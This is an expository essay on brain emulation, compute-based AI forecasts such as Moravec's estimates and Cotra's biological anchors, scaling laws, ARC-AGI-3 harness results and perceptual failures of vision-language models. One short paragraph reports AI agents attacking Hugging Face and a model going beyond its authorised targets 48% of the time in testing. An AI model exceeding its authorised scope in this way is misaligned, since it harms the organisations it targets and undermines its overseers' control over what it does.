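Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the connectome of the adult fly brain to build a model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Every neuron follows the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, the same kind of simple model that CerebroSim uses. The team estimated whether each synapse is excitatory or inhibitory using software that predicts which neurotransmitter a neuron releases. The model's wiring comes from a real brain, but most of the rules for how its neurons behave are guesses that the team applied to every cell.

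In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes how the researchers sent artificial sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. The resulting pattern matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also identified taste-responsive neurons that a fly needs to start feeding, and it reproduced the circuit a fly uses to groom its antennae. These results count as predictions because nobody had tuned each synapse to produce them.

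Futurism reports that the model predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The 2024 model had no body to move, so the number presumably refers to predictions about which neurons fire or matter in the few circuits that the team examined. It is good evidence that wiring alone can explain some simple reflexes, but we can infer very little from it about flight, courtship or memory, which the team did not test.

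### The embodied fly of 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly with this brain model inside it. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Headlines such as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* followed. The company's announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The first multi behavior brain upload*, attributed the behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

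Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. The project joined parts that other groups had already published: Shiu's brain model, a model of the fly's visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a physically realistic body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals from the body to the brain and commands from the brain to the body. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, the activity spreads through the connectome, and certain neurons then trigger grooming.

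Eon's team reads those commands from only a handful of descending neurons, which carry signals out of the brain. A real fly has over 1,000 of them. One pair steers, another neuron sets the walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, determine how the legs move. The team chose by hand how strongly each brain signal affects the body. It also describes the visual input as "decorative", because what the fly sees has little effect on what it does.

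The connectome determines when the fly turns, grooms or eats, while other software controls how it walks. Eon Systems also acknowledges that learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing, and that the demonstration does not prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Shiu agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it "is not a full blown copy of a fly".

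That article is mostly about a warning from Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington. Her team attached a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and used reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, which shows that training can make up for the wrong brain, so a realistic walk is no evidence that the brain behind it belongs to a fly.

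Srinivas Turaga, who works on fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that a random network might do as well as Eon's, and that nobody could tell because the company had not published enough detail. The obvious test is to shuffle the connections in the brain model, change nothing else, and see whether the fly still finds the food and grooms at the right time. Eon's account includes no such comparison. If the fly failed with shuffled connections, that would support the company's claim about the circuits. Until that test is done, the best evidence for the brain model is the 2024 work on taste and grooming, and the video adds little to it.

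### The minimum for an emulation

The table rates the 2024 fly model on Zanichelli and colleagues' seven scales for a minimal brain emulation. Their online summary sets a minimum for five of the seven.

| Scale | Minimum | Top of the scale | Shiu's fly model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Accurate connectome | Accurate connectome | Connectome of one fly |
| Neurons included | About the whole brain | About the whole body | About the whole brain |
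| Cell types | Some variety, such as several kinds of inhibitory neuron | Many types, perhaps with non-neuronal cells | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Neuron model | Point neurons | Neurons with compartments | Point neurons |
| Time resolution | Fine enough for spikes | Microseconds or less | Fine enough for spikes |
| Plasticity | None listed | Synapses that grow and disappear | Largely missing |
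| Neuromodulation | None listed | Several interacting systems with feedback | Largely missing |

By this measure, the fly model meets every minimum requirement except the one on cell types. It comes far closer to the minimum than any model of a mammal's brain, including CerebroSim, which has over 600,000 times as many neurons. Beyond the minimum, Zanichelli and colleagues want to know how well a model predicts activity, whether it works in situations outside the data used to build it, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years.

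The minimum does not require any learning. Schons, who led the project behind these criteria, sets a stricter standard in his Asimov Press essay, requiring plasticity, some non-neuronal cells, and systems such as hormones. No existing model has all of these, so by his standard nobody has emulated any animal's brain, and the worm and fly models are partial copies that get a few behaviours right.

### Predicting a brain from the outside

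Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a different kind of model on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the researchers intend to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. They will use it to train a foundation model, a large artificial neural network that others can adapt to many tasks. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

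Volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember things and describe them, first in a functional MRI machine and then in a helmet that detects the magnetic fields of active neurons. The MRI machine has an unusually strong magnet and can locate activity to within about a millimetre, while the helmet can time it to within a millisecond. Chan (2026) explains in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the team wants both because the MRI cannot follow fast changes and the helmet has difficulty locating the source of a signal. As of 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit volunteers.

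The goal is to predict how a person's brain will respond to a sight, a task or a treatment. The psychologist and computer scientist Daniel Yamins gives the example of finding where to intervene to move a diseased brain to a healthy state. The team plans to test its predictions on conditions kept out of the training data and compare them with the predictions of simpler models.

None of this would make the model an emulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense. Its units would be artificial, and training would set the connections between them, which need not match the synapses in anyone's brain. An MRI scan with millimetre resolution also reduces the activity of each cubic millimetre to a single number that reflects its blood supply. The human connectome sample is about that size and contains some 16,000 cells.

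Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model required to match both kinds of scan, as well as behaviour, will produce finer detail than either scan, perhaps as fine as electrodes inside the brain can provide. If so, this would narrow the gap. Researchers could test the idea on patients who already have electrodes for medical reasons. But a huge number of different firing patterns would look identical in both scanners, so researchers could not tell from the data alone which one occurred. Even a successful model would only predict activity better, and the wiring would remain unknown.

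### What the maps would cost, and when

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years. In his Asimov Press essay, Schons now expects the same map to take about five years and $100 million, 70 to 200 times cheaper than the Wellcome estimate.

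He bases this on three inventions. Expansion microscopy uses a swelling gel to enlarge the tissue up to twenty times, so that ordinary light microscopes can show fine detail. A second method labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes it easier to follow. The third is PATHFINDER, a Google program that checks about 67,200 cubic microns of traced tissue an hour. If that is the speed of one copy, it would take about 850 years to check a mouse brain, but 170 copies could finish in five.

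Whether Schons's or Wellcome's figure is closer depends mostly on proofreading, which makes up nearly all of the cost in the 2023 estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest software cuts the cost of proofreading to about the cost of imaging. With Wellcome's imaging costs, the total would then be $400 million to $600 million, so Schons's figure also requires imaging to become several times cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues still call proofreading an important bottleneck for mammals, whose neurons are large and have complicated shapes. No one has yet tried these methods on a whole mouse brain, so Schons's estimate is a projection from much smaller samples.

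The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 a neuron for the first worm to roughly $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. At Schons's mouse price, about $1.40 a neuron, a human connectome would cost around $120 billion. It would cost about twice that if the price depends on tissue volume, because a human brain has about 2,600 times the volume of a mouse's but only 1,200 times the neurons. Mapping a human brain therefore requires either another large fall in price or a bigger budget than neuroscience has ever had.

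These figures cover only the wiring. The recordings and experiments needed to find the rules would cost extra, and nobody knows how many would be enough, so the date of a full emulation is harder to estimate than the price of a map. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fly and the young zebrafish in three to eight years, and Schons thinks a human brain will likely run on a computer within a few decades. The first forecast will be easier to check. If no fly emulation has passed tests of learning and unfamiliar situations by 2034, the human forecast will look too optimistic, even if maps have become much cheaper.

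## What more computing power does and does not buy

Copying a brain requires a map of it, but Hans Moravec thought engineers could match human intelligence without one, by writing efficient programs for the jobs that brains do. He thought they had not yet done so mainly because their computers were too slow. His forecasts are the best-known case for expecting brain-level hardware to bring brain-level intelligence.

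### Moravec's forecasts

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used robot vision as evidence that ability rises with computing speed, which he measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). One MIPS was enough to track a white line, and 100 were enough to follow a road. He estimated that a rough sense of three-dimensional space would take 1,000 MIPS and finding objects in clutter would take 10,000. Using his retina calculation, he estimated that the whole brain was equivalent to 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

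Moravec used chess to check his estimate. An ordinary computer would need about 3 million MIPS to examine positions as fast as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That is roughly a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case the close match between Kasparov and Deep Blue supported the estimate. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, so he could have defended a very different estimate in the same way.

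Moravec also attributed AI's slow progress to a lack of computing power. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but most AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because researchers had started on the largest machines of the day and moved to cheaper ones as their funding shrank. After 1990, the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and they began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country.

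In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he put the brain at 10^12 operations per second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised his estimate to 10^13, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he raised it to 10^14 and expected a home computer to reach that before 2030. He kept nearly the same date despite this last tenfold increase because the price of computing was falling faster than he had expected.

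Ray Kurzweil expected brain-level hardware by about 2020 and human-level AI by about 2030. He allowed the extra decade for software, which he thought people could develop only once they had the fast machines. Bostrom (1998) made a case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century.

The hardware arrived roughly when expected. By Carlsmith's figures, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 ran at 10^14 FLOP/s, but it did not give its buyers a machine with a person's range of abilities.

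### The missing software

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, believed that existing computers were fast enough. He thought the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

The economist Robin Hanson made a more specific objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He noted that Moravec took his examples of progress from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computer speed was the obstacle there, and had instead chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much knowledge a program contained. If they were right, Moravec had looked only at problems where faster machines were bound to help.

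Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster computers would speed up the collection of that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in an extreme case, such as a few researchers receiving an enormous computer overnight. He still thought that, under the conditions of the time, computing power determined the rate of progress.

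He illustrated this with a simple model. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The computers must become a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings, so the hardware is ready in year 20. If funders kept only ten researchers and bought each a supercomputer, it would be ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that the model needed to include the number of trials and the cost of each one.

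Moravec thought that faster computers let researchers try more programs, and that enough trials would turn up one that worked. He therefore never thought that speed alone was enough. In 1998, people still did most of this trial and error by hand.

### Turning computation into software

Machine learning has taken over much of the work of designing programs, and Moravec saw this begin. When ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on features that people had designed. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, new programs learned unfamiliar typefaces from examples. He also predicted that manufacturers would train programs on large central computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, and then copy the result into every robot they sold.

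An artificial neural network contains parameters, adjustable numbers that play a role similar to synaptic weights. During training, a computer runs the network on examples and measures the error in its output. It then calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the error, and changes it slightly. Repeating these steps a huge number of times creates a program in the parameters without anyone writing it.

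For a language model, a common rule of thumb gives the cost:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Producing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

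This is training compute, the total number of operations it takes to make a model. Running compute is the number of operations per second needed to use the model afterwards. The estimates for the brain, such as 10^15 FLOP/s, are for running compute, so we have to multiply them by a length of time before comparing them with a training run.

### A lifetime of computation

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for Open Philanthropy, made this comparison. She assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

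10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The largest published estimate for a training run in September 2025 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI, which made the estimate, still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in July 2026. Companies often keep these figures secret, so there may have been larger runs. The Grok 4 estimate is also quite uncertain, because Epoch AI based it largely on vague public statements from xAI.

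The comparison depends on which estimate of the brain's computation is correct:

| Brain's running compute (FLOP/s) | Total over 10^9 seconds (FLOP) | Grok 4's training compute compared with this total |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 times as much |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times as much |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times as much |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | One two-thousandth |

If the brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s or less, a shortage of training operations can't explain why Grok 4 lacks abilities that a 30-year-old has. Today's training methods must get less out of each operation than the brain does, unless the brain has some advantage that a count of its lifetime operations leaves out. They also get less out of each example. Cotra calculated that GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read.

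This favours the sceptic's view that something other than computing power is missing. But a wasteful method can still work if computation becomes cheap enough. If the brain runs at 10^21 FLOP/s, even the largest training runs have used less computation than a brain does in one lifetime, so a believer in computing power could reasonably say that the idea has hardly been tested. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would pass 10^30 FLOP around 2030.

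### What evolution supplied

A newborn's brain already contains useful structure. Cotra suggests that babies may start with some grasp of faces, the structure of language, the edges between objects, and simple physics. If so, part of what an adult knows came from evolution, and the 10^24 figure leaves out the computation needed to find it.

Cotra also estimated that cost. The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, worth about 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

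10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

AI developers almost certainly don't have to repeat all of evolution's work. If they did, they would need 200 trillion times Grok 4's training compute, and the sceptic would be right for a very long time. Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, and so selected for intelligence only indirectly. Cotra notes that engineers could use smaller populations and clearer measures of success.

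Everything evolution found also had to fit in the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. Storing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take more than 100,000 times as much space, so the genome can't contain a list of synaptic weights. It can specify how the brain grows, how its synapses change, and perhaps some built-in tendencies. This small amount of information could still have taken a long search to find, just as a short password can take a long time to guess.

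AI developers also have a head start. They train language models on text that contains what billions of people have worked out, and they reuse network designs from earlier research. They also run many experiments before each large training run, and Epoch AI distinguishes the computation in the final run from the total that companies use for research and development. Nobody knows how these advantages compare with what a baby inherits, so we can't treat 10^24 FLOP as the minimum or the maximum that a machine would need.

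### Biological anchors

Cotra used the lifetime and evolution figures as two of six "biological anchors" for forecasting transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She based the others on a network with about ten times the brain's running compute. For these she used the formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations for each second of experience. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples needed to train a model with that many parameters. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. H can be about a second for guessing the next word, but might be years for planning a career. For the three neural-network anchors, Cotra took F to be about 10^16 and P about 3 × 10^14.

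| Anchor | Assumption | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one human upbringing | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback takes 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with a horizon of years | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 |
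| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10^41 |

The lifetime figure is 10,000 times higher than the simple multiplication gives. Cotra raised it to 10^27 partly because man-made things tend to take far more resources to produce than their natural counterparts. She raised it again because, if transformative AI were cheap to build, some company would already have been tempted to build it.

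According to Epoch AI, she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, the three neural-network anchors a combined 65%, and the genome and evolution anchors 10% each. The last 10% was for the chance that all six were too low. She combined these with forecasts of prices, spending and better algorithms, and got a median date of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He thinks Cotra was right that progress would come from larger training runs, and that her main mistake was about algorithms. She expected "effective compute", which counts more efficient algorithms as extra hardware, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, because computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. Over five years, that is an increase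 of about 140,000-fold, compared with 600-fold at the rate she expected.

When John Crox put the new rates into a later version of the model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but the match is weak support because many current forecasters look at the same trends.

Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so we can use these rates to check the lowest anchors. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training in 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is ten times the lifetime median and about a hundredth of the short-horizon median. No AI system had matched the Industrial Revolution's impact by then, so the lifetime anchor now looks too low, while the higher anchors are still untested. If algorithms improved by only 30% a year, as Cotra had assumed, Grok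 4's training was equivalent to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, below even the lifetime median.

Other critics questioned how the anchors were built. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two assumptions, chiefly that computing would keep getting cheaper. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment that Alexander repeated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, criticized Cotra's estimate of how much less efficient machines are than brains, which she had based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He argued that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they were poor evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

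### More computation or better methods

*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, is the best-known defence of computing power. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, the winning programs relied on massive search, and in speech and vision, learned programs replaced hand-designed ones.

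Sutton argued in the essay for seeking methods that keep improving when they get more computation. He didn't claim that computation is all anyone needs, though people sometimes cite the essay that way. Many methods don't improve with more computation. For example, a program that follows a fixed list of rules gives the same answers on a faster machine, only sooner. Sutton has since expressed doubts about language models too, because they depend so heavily on imitating what people wrote.

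Training a language model is a method that does keep improving, and researchers have measured how fast. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, for the error L that a model makes when it predicts the next token:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A and B are constants, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited N and D, because text is partly unpredictable. Making both N and D ten times larger takes 100 times the computation and roughly halves each of the last two terms.

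Extra computation reliably reduces the error, but each further reduction takes far more computation than the last. The formula covers only one kind of architecture, trained on one kind of data. We can't use it to predict which abilities a model will have at a given error, or to determine whether predicting text well enough would amount to general intelligence.

Grok 4 shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of computation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's total. Some observers suspect that xAI's algorithms were worse than its rivals'. But even with identical methods, Hoffmann's formula implies that 3.3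 times the computation would reduce the avoidable error by less than a fifth. Observers should therefore have expected a small lead at most, and its absence is only weak evidence that scaling has stopped working.

Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve vary widely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019 an image classifier needed 44 times less computation to match a well-known network from 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3-fold, reasoning that progress on a narrow benchmark probably overstates progress on general abilities. The later estimate for the most advanced models is threefold a year. Over ten years, the computation needed for the same result would fall about 14-fold at the lowest rate, 200-fold at the middle rate and 59,000-fold at the highest.

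Alexander argues that the older figure came from an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the improvements, and that harder tasks leave more room for improvement. If he is right, the rate of algorithmic progress varies by task, and forecasters of general intelligence have to guess which tasks resemble it most.

Computing power and algorithms also depend on each other. Transformer reports that the large AI companies spend heavily on experiments to find out which methods work before committing to a big training run. More hardware lets them test more ideas. Moravec had expected this kind of trial and error to produce the software, though he imagined far more of it happening in robotics.

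### One model under two harnesses

The software around a finished model can matter as much as its training. An example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how well a system learns something new. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with human players.

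OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the games in September 2026 under two harnesses, the programs that pass information between a model and its task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed long histories instead of letting them grow. The foundation repeated the test with different amounts of reasoning allowed:

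| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

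The best scores under the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same trained model. On games that Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the higher-scoring one and finished about 3.7 times as fast. Better memory therefore raised the score while reducing the computation.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game from scratch on every turn. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimate that the average human tester scored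 48%.

This partly supports the sceptic, because a model with plenty of computation did badly without a good memory. But OpenAI fixed much of the problem by changing two settings, which required no major scientific breakthrough. A low score on an intelligence test can therefore result from a poor setup alone.

Comparisons between models need the same care. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but the scores alone don't show how much of it came from more training and how much from better training methods.

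Astra's efficiency is harder for sceptics to explain. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, when run with the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort. The foundation had expected machines to need far more exploration than people.

The result also weakens one of Cotra's reasons in 2020 for doubting the genome anchor, which was that no model could yet learn complex new skills, such as games, from a few minutes of experience. Astra can now learn at least some unfamiliar games from very little experience. It had an enormous amount of training first, but human players also have years of practice at other things.

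### How general the systems are

OpenAI claims successes beyond puzzle games. It says Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing conjecture that any network of points and lines has a collection of loops that together use every line exactly twice, unless removing a single line would cut part of the network off. Sol also completed a randomly generated daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended. These are OpenAI's own reports, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that more computation has produced only narrow programs.

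For longer work, the usual measure is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that the time horizons of leading systems had reached hours and were approaching a day.

A 50% success rate is a low standard, though, since a person who can do a day's work can usually do it again the next day. If a project had ten stages and a system succeeded at each stage half the time, it would complete the whole project about once in a thousand attempts, unless someone caught and fixed its mistakes.

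Reliability also includes staying within the task. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorised targets when a task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without its usual safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a company's next model is most likely to pass a test built around one failure the company already knows about.

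Open-ended research is harder to judge. A conjecture is stated precisely and other people can check a proof of it, but a scientist often has to decide which question is worth asking and when a disappointing result is a reason to give up. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test these decisions, because every game has fixed rules and a definite goal. Partly for this reason, ARC Prize does not describe Astra as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize is still working out how to test open-ended innovation.

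The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that training larger networks will not produce general intelligence. He thinks these networks handle cases like their training data well and unfamiliar ones badly. He would therefore expect them to be unreliable, since a task that looks routine to a person may be unusual for the model. He recommends combining networks with the explicit symbols and rules used in older AI programs.

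Both sides of this argument could cite ARC Prize's observations of Astra. The model wrote its notes in a compact code, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. In a separate test where it could run programs, it wrote its own maze solvers and search tools. Marcus could take this as evidence that intelligent systems need symbols. But the model was trained with ordinary methods and invented the symbols by itself, so someone who expects scaling to continue could reply that training will produce other missing parts in the same way.

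Alexander is closer to the second group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic of Cotra's report, had expected an overhaul of AI methods. Alexander points out that this has not happened and that measured progress has been smooth. The largest change he identifies came around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation to reason before answering. He considers this a bend in the trend rather than a new approach.

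How we classify that change matters because the computing-power proposition is about today's methods with "no new ideas". By Alexander's growth rates, extra computation accounts for slightly more than half of the yearly improvement in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and better algorithms account for the rest. No one has held the methods fixed for several years and increased only the computing power, so the proposition in its strict form is untested. It may well be true and still be a poor guide to what AI companies will build, because they use much of their new hardware to look for better methods.

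## Whether current systems can see and act

Most leading AI models now accept pictures as well as text, so they no longer lack a sensor. It is less clear how well they use those pictures and whether they can act on what they see.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He thought the reason was that animals' senses and muscles had evolved over an immense time, while abstract reasoning is a recent human skill. Seeing feels easy because we don't notice the work our brains do, so how easy a task feels is a bad guide to how easy it is for a machine to do. If he was right, a model that proves theorems may still see poorly, so its sight has to be tested directly.

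### How a picture becomes text

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many of these models use what Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, call late fusion, in which one network processes the picture before another reads the question:

1. The program resizes the picture and cuts it into square patches. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, a picture of 336 by 336 pixels gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches.
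2. A network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. It compares the patches with each other, so a vector can also reflect what is in the rest of the picture.
3. A smaller network, the projection layer, converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words.
4. The language model processes the converted vectors together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time.

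Detail can disappear at every step. Resizing can blur a thin line. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't favour the details that the question is about. The language model may misread the vectors or give more weight to what it learned from text. If it reasons in words before answering, it may also work from its own description of the picture, and a description such as "a wavy line" fits millions of different lines. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) points out that language comes in discrete units, but visual concepts do not always divide up so neatly.

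Researchers can find where a detail was lost by training a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to answer the question directly from the encoder's vectors. If the probe succeeds, the encoder kept the detail and the fault lies in a later part of the system.

### Scoring well without looking

A model can also do well on a vision test by ignoring the pictures. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, cite a finding that models could score 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, when nobody showed them the images. Suppose every question had four possible answers, and the model worked out a share k of them from the text and guessed the rest:

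k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.429, so k ≈ 0.24

Out of 1,000 questions, the model would work out about 240 and guess another 190 correctly. Someone who saw only the final score might think it understood more than two-fifths of the pictures, though it had seen none of them. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues say 42.9% of the questions don't need an image, but if that figure is a test score, it includes lucky guesses and the actual share is smaller.

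Other tests have the same problem as MMMU. According to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, a study of 18 widely used vision-language tests found that many of their questions do not depend on the picture.

The simplest precaution is to rerun the test without the images and see how far the score falls. Researchers can also use plain shapes, which require no knowledge of the world, or familiar objects with something changed, so that the well-known answer is wrong. They can generate new pictures with a computer program, because a model may have memorised any question already on the internet. They can also give people the same questions to check that the answers are visible in the pictures.

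### Circles, lines and five-legged animals

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues built a test called BlindTest from plain shapes. Its seven tasks included counting how often two lines cross, deciding whether two circles overlap, and naming the letter inside a red oval. The four commercial models they tested in 2024 averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78%. The researchers expected people to score 100%.

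The word "blind" in the paper's title is an exaggeration. The models did almost perfectly when the shapes were far apart, and got worse as the shapes got closer together or overlapped. Linear probes on two small open models could tell whether circles overlapped, and count line crossings, with over 99% accuracy. So in at least those two models, the encoder kept the information but the language model failed to use it.

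Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things by adding a leg to birds and mammals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row or column to game boards. They then asked five models to count the legs, stripes, rows or columns. The models scored 100% on the original pictures, but they could have produced those answers without using the pictures, from facts in their training data such as that dogs have four legs. On the altered pictures they averaged 17%. One of the seven tasks raised that average because it used yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing scores about 50%. The models averaged 11% on the other six tasks, including 2% on animal legs.

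About three-quarters of the models' answers matched the unaltered object. Removing the background more than doubled the average score, to 38%, which suggests that the surroundings had helped trigger the familiar answer. Asking the models to check their work made little difference. A linear probe could still count the legs with 95% accuracy, so the vectors again contained information about the extra leg. People with a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the questions were hard to answer at a glance.

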